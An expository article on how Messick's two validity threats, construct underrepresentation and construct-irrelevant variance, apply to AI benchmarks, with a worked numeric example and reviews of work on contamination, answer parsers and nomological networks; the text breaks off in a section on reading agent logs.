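# Construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance in AI benchmarks

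## Messick's two threats to the meaning of a test score

Construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance are two ways a test score can mislead its readers. Underrepresentation occurs when a test covers too little of the attribute its makers want to measure. Irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ for reasons unrelated to that attribute. Both terms come from educational and psychological testing, and AI researchers have borrowed them to examine benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. A developer who reports that a model solved 84% of a set of mathematics problems usually wants readers to conclude something about the model's mathematical reasoning, and that conclusion can be wrong even if the 84% is accurate.

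Samuel Messick (1931–1998) was an American psychologist who spent nearly his whole career at the Educational Testing Service, a US organisation that develops and studies large testing programmes. He worked on personality measurement and, from the 1960s on, on what justifies drawing a conclusion from a test score. *Validity* (Messick, 1989), a 91-page handbook chapter, sets out his theory in full. The definitions below follow *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995), a much shorter article in *American Psychologist*.

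### What has to be valid

A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or mathematical reasoning, that testers cannot observe directly and so try to measure through behaviour they can observe. Messick used "score" broadly, for any summary of regularities in performance, such as an exam mark, a clinician's rating or a judgement on a portfolio of work. He explicitly included scores that describe groups, institutions and objects as well as persons, so a benchmark accuracy counts as a score in his sense.

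Messick also insisted that the score is not the construct, though some psychologists had held that a construct is whatever the test measures. He saw a test as one of an open-ended set of indicators of the construct. For example, solving word problems indicates mathematical reasoning, but so does writing a proof or finding the mistake in someone else's.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. AI papers often use a shorter definition. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), for instance, describes construct validity as concerning whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. That wording makes validity sound like a property a test either has or lacks. "Validity is not a property of the test," Messick wrote, but of what people take the scores to mean, because a score depends on who responds and in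 what circumstances, as well as on the questions.

In one of Messick's examples, an exam in some subject uses difficult prose, so weak readers do badly. Their scores are too low as a measure of subject knowledge. But if an employer uses the same exam to predict performance in a job that demands both the knowledge and the reading, the reading demand is relevant and the same scores may serve well. Only the conclusion that someone draws from the scores has changed. The claim "this benchmark is valid" is therefore incomplete unless someone specifies the conclusion, the kind of model, and the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, software and output rules under which a model takes the benchmark.

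Before Messick, textbooks divided validity into three types. Content validity concerned whether the questions sampled the subject, criterion validity whether scores predicted some outcome, and construct validity whether they reflected a theoretical attribute. Test developers tended to treat the three as substitutes and to supply whichever was convenient. Messick folded them into a single judgement, which he called construct validity, and distinguished six aspects of the evidence for it:

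- content: whether the tasks are relevant to the construct and representative of it;
- substantive: whether test-takers actually use the mental processes that the theory assumes;
- structural: whether the scoring rule matches the structure of the construct;
- generalizability: whether the interpretation holds for other tasks, settings and groups;
- external: whether scores correlate with other measures in the pattern that the theory predicts;
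- consequential: what follows from using the scores.

The consequential aspect is the unusual one, and some measurement specialists objected even then that it overloads the concept of validity. But Messick thought harm counts against the interpretation of a score only when it comes from a defect in the measurement. Suppose a hospital rejects a capable AI model because the scoring software could not read its answers. Any harm that results comes from such a defect. If the hospital rejects a model that really is incapable, someone may still be harmed, but Messick would have called that a policy problem.

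### Construct underrepresentation

A test underrepresents its construct when, in Messick's words, it is "too narrow" and omits important dimensions of the construct. For example, a test of anxiety that recorded only heart rate and sweating would omit the emotional and cognitive sides of anxiety.

A benchmark usually underrepresents a construct by leaving out a type of task. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a study of moral reasoning that uses only variants of the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five). Such a study leaves out care, virtue and culture-specific moral ideas. Lin draws on Messick's unified view of validity but calls this threat "domain undersampling".

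A test can omit processes as well as topics, and Messick asked for coverage of both. A mathematics benchmark might include every topic in the curriculum but grade only the final number. It would then never require a model to write an argument that a mathematician could check, and adding more topics would not fix that.

He also noticed a practical cause. Long, realistic tasks take so much time that a test can include only a few of them, and a few tasks cannot cover much of a domain. The same tradeoff between realism and breadth applies to benchmarks on which an AI model works for hours on each software project. Each task may resemble real work more than a short coding puzzle does, but the full set covers fewer kinds of work.

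Underrepresentation makes a score too high for a model that is weak on the missing tasks and too low for one that is strong on them.

### Construct-irrelevant variance

Messick defined construct-irrelevant variance as "excess reliable variance", which comes either from other constructs or from the method of testing. "Variance" here means differences between scores, and "reliable" means the differences recur when the same test-takers take the test again. He divided construct-irrelevant variance by whether it hurts or helps particular test-takers.

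Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low for some test-takers. His example is again the subject test with heavy reading demands, which understates what poor readers and people with limited English know. A strict answer format can also make an AI model's score too low. Many benchmarks use a small program called a parser to extract the final answer from the model's text. If the parser accepts only "0.75", a model that correctly writes "three quarters" loses the point. That lost point is an error if the score is used to support a claim about mathematical reasoning, but it may be relevant to a buyer who needs the model to feed answers to other software.

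Construct-irrelevant easiness makes scores too high for some test-takers. It can come from clues in the wording or layout of a question, which let people answer correctly without the skill, or from familiarity with the material. Messick mentioned a reading passage that some readers already know well, and a piece of music in a sight-reading exam that some performers have practiced beforehand. Those performers may play the piece well, but their performance isn't evidence of sight-reading. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, extend the idea to job candidates who take a test of working with AI and just hand in the AI's answer.

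For AI models, the closest parallel to the drilled score is contamination, the presence of benchmark items or close relatives of them in a model's training data. Authors differ on how close the relative has to be. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, refers only to exposure to benchmark data during training. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, separate exact duplicates, which repeat a test item verbatim apart from formatting, from semantic duplicates, which look different but share its logical core, so that learning to solve the duplicate is enough to solve the test item. In one of their pairs, a short programming exercise, the benchmark's solution and the training document use different code to flatten a nested list. When the duplicate differs this much, leaking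 the test becomes hard to distinguish from teaching the subject, and Messick himself called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious".

Psychometricians already looked for such items by testing for differential item functioning, which an item shows if it is easier for one group than for another group of equal ability. Messick remarked that analysts who do this are mainly looking for irrelevant difficulty. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, use the method to look for irrelevant easiness. They describe a contaminated item as one that is easier for the models that memorised it.

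Messick wrote that both threats "are operative in all assessments", not just in unusually careless ones. A single test can omit part of the construct while also measuring something outside it. Finding these threats in a benchmark therefore settles little unless they are large enough to overturn the conclusion that someone wants to draw.

### Why repeating the test does not help

Random error is a separate problem. A model's score would change a little if the benchmark's makers happened to pick different questions, or if the model ran again, because models usually choose their words partly by chance. These changes raise the score as often as they lower it, so their effect shrinks as the number of questions and runs grows. Statisticians know how to estimate this error, and NIST, the US standards institute, has published a more precise method, illustrated with 22 language models on three benchmarks.

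A simple sum keeps the parts separate. It is an illustration and not Messick's own notation:

*observed score = performance on the covered part of the construct + stable irrelevant influences + random error*

Irrelevant variance enters through the middle term, which is positive for irrelevant easiness and negative for irrelevant difficulty. Underrepresentation is the gap between performance on the covered part of the construct and performance on the whole construct. The sum has no term for this gap, so even careful estimates of the three terms on the right will not reveal it.

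The standard statistics of testing can make the middle term harder to notice. In classical test theory, which Peh and colleagues summarise, an observed score is a true score plus an error, $X = T + E$, and reliability $\rho$ is the share of the variation in $X$ that comes from $T$. The "true" score is defined as the average a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the same procedure, so it includes any stable irrelevant influence, such as the musician's having drilled the piece. Making a test $k$ times longer with equivalent questions raises its reliability to $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. A test with a reliability of 0.6 gets to 0.75 at double length and to about 0.86 at four times the length. All of that gain comes from averaging out $E$, so the stable irrelevant influence remains in the score.

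Bach (2023), in *Psychometrics in experimental psychology*, uses simulated data to show that the more reliable of two measures can be the worse measure of learning. In the simulation, 100 people learn equally well to associate a tone with an electric shock. One measure, based on the startle reflex, detects the learning clearly in everyone, but its scores on two occasions correlate at only 0.01 because the differences between people's scores are just noise. A second measure, based on skin conductance, detects the learning less clearly but is far more reliable, because Bach made some people's skin consistently react more strongly than others'.

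Combining flawed benchmarks reduces errors that are independent from one benchmark to the next. Kearns observes that there are many mathematics benchmarks, and that combining them should improve the estimate of mathematical ability "simply by the law of large numbers". But combining benchmarks does not remove the effects of influences they share, such as similar answer formats or training data that contain most of the popular tests, and it cannot add a kind of task that all of them omit.

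### A worked example

In an invented example, two models take a benchmark of mathematical word problems. Model A can solve 80% of such problems and model B can solve 82%. A's training data contained 20% of the benchmark's items, and A gets all of those right. It solves 80% of the rest, so it scores 20 + (0.8 × 80) = 84%. B has seen none of the items, but the parser rejects 5% of its correct answers, so it scores 0.95 × 82 = 77.9%.

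Now suppose readers take the score as a measure of mathematical reasoning, and that mathematical reasoning is half solving word problems and half writing proofs. A succeeds on 30% of proofs and B on 70%. Over the whole construct, A therefore scores 55% and B scores 76%.

| | Model A | Model B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 84% | 77.9% | A by 6.1 points |
| True rate on word problems | 80% | 82% | B by 2 points |
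| True rate on word problems and proofs | 55% | 76% | B by 21 points |

Replacing the reported scores with the true ones shifts the comparison by 27.1 points in B's favour. Construct-irrelevant variance accounts for 8.1 of those points. Contamination inflated A's score by 4 points (irrelevant easiness), and the parser lowered B's by 4.1 (irrelevant difficulty). Construct underrepresentation accounts for the other 19 points.

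Construct-irrelevant variance puts the wrong model on top, although construct underrepresentation has the larger effect on the scores. With a clean set of word problems and a tolerant parser, B would lead by 2 points, so the benchmark would rank the two models correctly but badly understate B's advantage. Either source of irrelevant variance is enough to reverse the order. A leads by 84 to 82 with only the contamination, and by 80 to 77.9 with only the strict parser.

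Still, such small distortions could reverse the order only because the narrow test had shrunk a 21-point difference to 2 points. If the test also included the proofs, B would lead by about 74 to 57, even with the same contamination and parser errors on the word problems. If A had also seen a fifth of the proofs, and the parser had marked 5% of B's correct proofs wrong, B would still lead by about 8 points.

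A larger benchmark would make A's false lead more convincing. With 500 word problems, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 2.5 points (treating the scores as independent), so A's lead of 6.1 points already passes the usual test of statistical significance. With 5,000 problems, a fifth of them again in A's training data, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points. The lead then looks beyond doubt, even though A is still the weaker model.

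The example deliberately shows a severe case of contamination, in which only A has seen the test. If both models had memorised the same fifth of the items, both scores would be too high, but contamination would not have changed their order. Xiao and Cheng found something closer to this milder pattern among 47 public models. The example is also simpler than practice because it gives the true rates. Researchers can't look these up for a real model, so they have to infer the size of each threat from other evidence.

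## The theoretical case for applying the two threats to AI, and the objections

### How the argument reached machine learning

Computer scientists came to these ideas partly through research on fairness. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) discussed software that scores people, such as the tools US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They argued that computer scientists confuse a construct with its operationalisation, the concrete measurement that stands in for it. In one of their examples, US health-care programmes wanted to give extra support to the patients who needed the most care, but relied on models that predicted which patients would cost the most. Costs depend on access to care as well as need. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs, and only 18% of the patients one model picked were Black.

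In Messick's terms, access to care caused construct-irrelevant variance. Measuring socioeconomic status by income alone, another of Jacobs and Wallach's examples, underrepresents the construct because it ignores wealth, education and occupation. The court tools have both problems. They treat arrests as crimes, which counts false arrests and misses crimes that never led to an arrest. Jacobs and Wallach cite Messick, chiefly on the consequences of using scores, but don't use either of his terms. They make the same two-sided demand by saying that a measurement should draw on "those—and only those" properties that relate to the construct. Other researchers have since used their scheme. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), for instance, applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

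*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to benchmarks. Its title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a last door, marked "Everything Else", that leads outside. The paper compares this museum to ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding.

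GLUE's makers chose its tasks from 30 proposals, which they gathered by informally surveying colleagues and filtered mainly on practical grounds such as licensing. The resulting benchmark barely tests whether a model can handle negation and doesn't test pragmatics (how context shapes what a sentence means). In ImageNet, 45% of the photographs came from the United States and about 1% from China. Both are cases of construct underrepresentation. GLUE also mixes knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, so a model can lose points on a language test because it doesn't know some fact. If the construct is command of the language, that difficulty is construct-irrelevant. Raji and colleagues don't classify these problems this way themselves. They don't cite Messick or use his terms, and they take their definition of construct validity from a 1998 article in an operations-management journal.

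Raji and colleagues conclude that no finite dataset can measure general ability, and that enlarging the dataset won't help. This goes further than Messick's theory requires. Every exam is finite, but examiners can still draw conclusions about a whole subject because someone has defined its scope and sampled it deliberately. GLUE's makers never defined the scope of "language understanding", and it's doubtful that anyone could do so for "general ability". So the argument is strong against claims of generality, such as Microsoft's statement in 2021 that a high score on GLUE's successor was "an important milestone toward general AI". It is much weaker against benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, which Raji and colleagues accept.

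Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the claim someone wants to make. Suppose a model solves most problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One person concludes that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another concludes that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Both have the same evidence, but the second conclusion goes much further beyond it and needs much more support.

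Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, to show how the evidence needed depends on the claim. Claiming only that a model answers such questions accurately requires evidence that the set covers the three subjects and that the result holds in other settings. Claiming that GPQA scores predict results on a doctoral qualifying exam requires comparing the two. A claim about general reasoning requires still more evidence, including evidence that GPQA measures reasoning and not just specialist knowledge or memorised answers.

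They cite Messick for "coverage deficiency" and "construct irrelevance", and suggest that time limits added some "construct-irrelevant hardness" for GPQA's human test-takers. But while Messick treats every kind of validity as part of construct validity, they side with the psychometricians Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who think a test that predicts something reliably can be valid for that use even if nobody agrees on what it measures. On this view, if olympiad scores predict accuracy in college linear algebra, a college doesn't need to settle whether the scores reflect reasoning or pattern recognition.

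The proposal's weak point is that it has no standard unit for measuring how far a claim goes beyond a score. Salaudeen and colleagues call their own grades for the GPQA claims subjective, and two careful reviewers could disagree about how much evidence is enough.

### What counts as irrelevant

Whether a skill is irrelevant depends on the purpose of the test, as Messick's own examples show. A student who understands mathematics but explains it badly will lose marks on an exam that asks for explanations. If the examiners want to measure mathematical knowledge, those lost marks are an error. But the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics wanted schools to develop "mathematical power", which includes communicating mathematical ideas, and on that definition the student should lose the marks. Similarly, Messick's subject exam written in difficult prose is flawed as a test of knowledge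 but useful to some employers.

A sceptic could conclude that "irrelevant" is just a label for whatever a critic dislikes about a test. Instruction-following in coding benchmarks shows why this worry is serious. Suppose a benchmark asks for a function with a particular name, in a single block of code without commentary, and automatically runs whatever the model returns. Suppose also that model C finds a correct algorithm for 90% of the problems but follows the format in only 80% of its answers, while model D finds a correct algorithm for 78% and follows the format in 97%. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, C scores 72% and D about 76%.

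Because of the format rules, D ranks first even though the other model is better at devising algorithms. That ranking is wrong for a researcher who wants to compare this ability, but right for a company that will run the code without anyone reading it, provided the company's format is about as strict as the benchmark's.

How the construct is defined affects what counts as an omission. If coding ability includes following instructions, a benchmark whose parser forgives every formatting mistake underrepresents the construct, because it removes a relevant demand. The same tolerance would remove irrelevant difficulty if the construct were skill with algorithms.

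Messick thought that whether a source of variance belongs to the construct, or instead offers a rival explanation of the scores, depends on how compelling the evidence and arguments are for including it. So it matters when a developer defines the construct. If a developer says before testing whether "coding ability" includes following a format, others can check the scores against that definition, but a developer who decides after seeing which model won can excuse almost any result.

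Sometimes the disagreement is about values, and evidence alone won't settle it. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, one of the court tools. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The company behind it replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. When the two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool like COMPAS can't meet both standards, so choosing one means choosing an idea of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach ask testers only to state which understanding of the construct they are using, not to resolve such disputes before measuring. AI "safety" could be disputed in a similar way, since one benchmark might reward every refusal of a suspicious request while another penalises needless refusals.

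Among sources of irrelevant variance, the objection is strongest for output rules, tools and time limits, because different users reasonably want different things. It is weakest for leaked answers, because few people care whether a model can repeat solutions it has already seen. Verbatim memorisation therefore distorts nearly every conclusion people want to draw about new problems.

### Who defines the construct

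Testers need an account of the construct to decide whether a skill belongs to it, but critics say Messick's framework doesn't tell them how to get one. The philosopher of science Freiesleben (2026) makes this criticism in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, which compares three accounts of construct validity to find which would help people who build benchmarks for large language models (LLMs).

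Freiesleben calls Messick's account of validity, which Michael Kane later refined, "inferential". On this account, validity depends on whether evidence and assumptions justify the step from a score to an interpretation or use. An advantage is that nobody has to prove that "reasoning" exists inside a model. But Freiesleben thinks the account ties validity to so many considerations, including ethical ones, that it becomes hard to say where anyone establishes it. His main complaint is that it focuses on what people conclude from a score and offers little help in working out what the construct is.

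Denny Borsboom's causal account is simpler and more demanding. It holds that a test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning exists and differences in reasoning cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can show this for LLMs, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble it. Researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling the location of Paris or adding numbers. A follower of Borsboom could reply that nobody should then claim to measure reasoning in a model. Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, since words for capabilities help people describe and predict what models do. His case against the causal account would weaken, though, if researchers found robust internal mechanisms for reasoning.

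Freiesleben prefers the oldest of the three, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a theory of how it relates to other constructs and to observable results. Freiesleben's example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Reasoning includes inductive tasks (continuing a sequence), deductive tasks (logical syllogisms) and planning. The theory also relates reasoning to other capabilities, such as working memory.

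Freiesleben wants researchers to build the network before the benchmark, because otherwise they have no independent list of what the benchmark should contain. A developer might collect logic puzzles because they are plentiful and easy to grade, and call the collection a reasoning benchmark. If "reasoning" means whatever the collection tests, nothing can be missing from it. A reviewer using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory could point out that the collection lacks induction and planning.

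The procedure he recommends has four steps:

1. Define the capability as a weighted set of tasks, and state how it should relate to other capabilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that its items represent the task and are independent of the models' training data.
3. Combine the task scores, and check whether the result correlates with other capabilities as the network predicts.
4. Where it doesn't, revise the benchmarks or the network.

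Freiesleben takes the term "construct underrepresentation" from a 2009 review by two psychologists, not from Messick. He calls the opposite danger "construct overrepresentation", meaning that a benchmark measures capabilities unrelated to its target. This is narrower than Messick's construct-irrelevant variance, which also covers effects of the testing method, such as an overly strict parser.

Building a network first does not guarantee full coverage, because benchmarks that follow a theory will leave out whatever the theory leaves out. More fundamentally, Borsboom doubts that many terms in psychology, if any, can be defined by their relations to other terms. Freiesleben answers that the problem may be the simple networks psychologists have had to use because they can't easily give the same people dozens of tests. Researchers can run as many benchmarks as they like on one model. That would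 give them a lot of data, but they would still need a theory. Salaudeen and colleagues also want networks to support claims about constructs, and they say AI still lacks an explicit one.

The three accounts may not compete. Kane accepts that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a network behind them, and Messick described the consequences of testing as part of a construct's nomological network. Freiesleben reports that some philosophers and psychometricians therefore propose combining the accounts, using networks to define the construct, inferential arguments to justify particular uses of the scores, and causal explanations where researchers can find them. He agrees that the nomological account would benefit from the inferential one as attention turns to legal and ethical questions. His disagreement with Messick and Kane is mostly about what to do first, and his order seems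 right for a word as loosely defined as "reasoning". A company that only wants to know whether a model can fill in its tax forms can skip the network and compare benchmark scores with the model's results on the forms.

### Constructs borrowed from people

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes human abilities, and its structure may not hold for language models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) call for AI-specific tests in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. Psychologists validate human tests on people, so even a well-established test needs new evidence before its scores mean anything for a model.

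Freiesleben thinks that researchers can't simply give models human intelligence tests such as the Wechsler scales and the Stanford–Binet, partly because the models may have seen the questions. New questions would solve only part of the problem, because the relations between abilities may also differ between people and models. People who reason well tend to have good working memories, but Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some language models do extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory.

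Such a result has at least two explanations. A benchmark may be faulty, or the theory may be wrong about models, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark developers are only starting to validate their benchmarks carefully. That is sensible while validation is this poor, but it would be risky as a permanent rule, because researchers could keep changing sound benchmarks until models looked more like people than they are.

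He starts from human theory anyway because it is mature and well supported by evidence, and because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever a benchmark's authors intend. A definition that follows human psychology at least matches what readers will assume. He expects that a network for models may eventually look different.

The second reason also supports the other side. People who hear that someone reasons well expect that person to cope with a complicated legal case. If abilities cluster differently in models, calling a score "reasoning" invites the same expectation of models, where it may be false. A narrower name, such as "accuracy on logic puzzles", would mislead fewer people. Still, a researcher could consistently follow Freiesleben as well as Sühr and colleagues, because he wants to borrow a human *theory* as a first draft, while their title rejects human *tests*.

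### What benchmarks can do without a construct

Many uses of benchmarks don't depend on measuring an ability like reasoning. Machine learning researchers have mostly used them to choose between methods, by splitting a dataset in two, training models on one part and seeing which does best on the other. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at a Max Planck institute in Germany, sets out the usual complaints about this practice, including that it narrows research, rewards gaming and transfers poorly to the real world. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and reports his view that they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, and that they drove progress anyway.

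Choosing a method requires only a ranking. Salaudeen and colleagues note that when a new architecture or training procedure does better on several benchmarks, it tends to do better on new tasks too. Errors that affect all models equally also don't change the ranking. One topic of Hardt's invited conference talk *The emerging science of benchmarks* (2024) was the external validity of rankings, meaning whether they hold up beyond the original test.

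Language models have weakened this defence. In the older practice, everyone trained on the same data. Now, as *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out, models train on huge collections of web text, and evaluators neither know nor control what a model has seen. Some models have seen more material resembling the test than others, which skews comparisons and can make the rankings unreliable. The construct also matters again as soon as someone says what the ranking measures. Claiming that C reasons better than D, rather than only that C beats D on this test, requires a theory of reasoning.

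Benchmarks can also answer specific questions. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, which builds and analyses benchmarks, lists several in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). The piece appeared in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose authors give their own opinions. One question is whether AI can learn on the fly. Epoch's EBR-bench has models play a long strategy board game repeatedly, and so far they have shown little or no improvement with practice. The benchmark compares a model's earlier and later games, so a quirk of the setup that lowers every result equally has little effect on the comparison. One board game can't represent all learning, but Burnham claims only that the benchmark would help people recognise the ability if it emerged.

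Burnham also thinks benchmarks can reveal whether progress has sped up. Epoch combines many scores into a single index, which works because the scores correlate strongly. He leaves open whether the index measures a general ability somewhat like IQ or reflects companies improving their models in many separate areas at once. A sudden acceleration would be visible either way, but he admits it would be easier to interpret if the index translated directly into real-world impact.

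Messick's threats also appear in Burnham's other questions, under different names. To find out how far leading models are ahead of their rivals, analysts have to allow for "benchmaxxing", in which developers pursue high scores while their models lag at the abilities the tests are supposed to measure. To find out whether skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks, Burnham wants benchmarks that are far from the training data, which keeps out irrelevant easiness, and free of other reasons why a model might do badly, which keeps out irrelevant difficulty.

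The exception is a benchmark whose tasks are valuable in themselves. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems contains unsolved mathematical problems with a reasonable chance of requiring new ideas. Burnham hopes that any solution will be worth examining, and a correct one settles the problem whatever ability produced it. Nobody needs the answers to the questions in most other benchmarks. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, Burnham calls the present a golden age of benchmarking because benchmarks can reveal more about more capable models. He also grants that benchmarks may help answer a shrinking share of people's questions about AI.

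## Evidence from inspecting and altering the tests

### Reading the benchmarks

The easiest way to look for either threat is to read a benchmark and the paper that introduced it. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 language model benchmarks this way. The reviewers searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, then used an AI model to discard papers that didn't fit and checked the rest manually. For each remaining benchmark, a team of 29 experts recorded how the construct was defined, how the items were chosen and how the answers were scored.

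Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they wanted to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. So about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Without such a definition, it's hard to say what a test of "harmlessness", for example, leaves out or wrongly includes. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers counted even an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better.

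The reviewers cite Messick on validity in general and don't use his two terms, but several of their findings fit one threat or the other. Convenience sampling, or taking whatever items are easy to get, creates a risk of construct underrepresentation. It was the only source of items in 12.3% of the benchmarks and one of several in another 27.0%. The reviewers' example is AIME, an American school mathematics contest that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a benchmark made of them gives little evidence of how well a model handles problems with large, awkward numbers. Convenience sampling is only a warning sign, though, because a freely available exam may cover its subject well.

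Required output formats can add difficulty unrelated to the skill being tested. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, at least some answers had to follow a structured format such as JSON. The reviewers point out that such formats can be hard in themselves, and that complicated instructions can hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. A format that mainly hurts weak models makes the gaps between models look too wide. The reviewers suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries, so that evaluators can tell a badly formatted answer from a wrong one.

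Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. This is a serious fault, but it concerns random error rather than construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time. The review covers only conference papers from 2018 to 2024, so it omits newer benchmarks and those that companies released without peer review, some of which may be influential.

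The reviewers also examine GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems, in detail and conclude that it is generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. Its makers wrote the questions from scratch, started from varied prompts to get a diverse set, and stated that the difficulty comes from reading comprehension as well as logic. They also noticed that arithmetic errors could hide good reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. But the calculator isn't part of the benchmark, so another evaluator may leave it out and get a lower score for a model that reasons equally well. The reviewers would prefer to let models answer with an expression, such as 17 × 24, and have the scoring software calculate the result.

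They are less comfortable with treating GSM8K as a test of general logical reasoning, a much broader construct that its questions underrepresent.

### Searching for missing content automatically

A reader can easily overlook something that isn't there. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, tried to find omissions automatically with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable concept and has a short automatic label. They ran the text of each benchmark through a model and recorded how strongly each feature responded. The coverage of concept $c$ in benchmark $b$ is then

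$$\text{coverage}(b,c) = \frac{\text{total response of } c \text{ over the items of } b}{\text{average of that total over all concepts}}$$

A value of 1 means that the concept gets average attention, and a value near 0 means that it is missing.

Their main analysis used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias, including GSM8K. They found that 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, were missing from all ten. Some were legal, such as regulatory compliance. Others concerned the AI model's own role, such as explaining why it needs more information. One of the best-covered concepts was English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams.

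A missing concept is evidence of construct underrepresentation only if it belongs to the construct. GSM8K, a math benchmark, doesn't need to cover regulatory compliance. The ten benchmarks together aren't meant to measure any single thing, so the 314 gaps matter only if one treats the whole set as a test of general ability. Nine of the ten benchmarks individually lack at least 30% of the concepts, but few of the concepts are relevant to any one benchmark. When Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge relevance, it rated between 4.9% and 34.5% of the concepts relevant, depending on the benchmark.

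They then asked a language model which of the missing concepts a benchmark should include. For AGI Eval, which they class as a reasoning benchmark, one answer was the need for a thorough and objective assessment of evidence. That seems reasonable, but it rests on a model's judgment of a one-line label. A theory of reasoning of the kind Freiesleben asks for would give a firmer basis.

A finding about SWE-Bench, where models fix bugs in real software projects, is easier to trust because anyone can check it without an autoencoder. The method flagged compilers and computer security as thinly covered, and the benchmark's twelve projects include no compiler or security software. The gap matters if the score is supposed to represent software engineering as a whole.

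The method can miss real gaps and may also report false ones. It can't detect that a concept is missing if the model has no feature for it. It can also count a concept as covered when the text only mentions it, so a pronoun puzzle would cover football if the people in it were watching a match. False gaps may arise because the coverage score uses only the benchmark's input text. A feature for a model explaining its limitations may not activate on an exam question, even if the right response is to explain them. The scores barely changed when Bohacek and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the items. But an autoencoder from a different model produced similar themes rather than the same list of concepts, so the figure of 314 is approximate.

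### Changing one thing

Reading a test can show where scores might go wrong, but rarely by how much. To measure the error, researchers need to change one thing and run the same models again. If a score changes, whatever they altered must have contributed to it.

In an early example, researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, and models did significantly worse on them. *Measuring what Matters* takes this as a likely sign of contamination, which assumes the new questions are no harder than the originals. Rewording the original questions avoids much of that problem because the mathematics stays the same, but a lower score could still reflect either memorised answers or a more general sensitivity to phrasing.

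Transluce, a laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems, ran a cleaner experiment with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on the cybersecurity benchmark InterCode. The model worked as an agent, running commands and reacting to the results. Transluce noticed that the agent kept trying to use software packages that the test environment didn't have. Installing them raised the share of tasks the agent solved from 68.6% to 78%.

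*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives this improvement as 10%, but it is 9.4 percentage points, or about 14% of the original score. The model and the tasks did not change, so the missing packages caused the loss. Their absence was an irrelevant difficulty for measuring how dangerous the model would be in the hands of an attacker, who could install whatever the model needed. A test of how well an agent copes with a bare machine should leave the packages out.

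### Reading what agents did

Transluce found the problem by reading logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent tried and what happened. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators of agents should always do this, because they can't tell from a pass or a fail how the agent got there. They write about threats to "internal validity", an older idea from the design of experiments, rather than using Messick's terms. They sort these threats by whether they make a score too high or too low.

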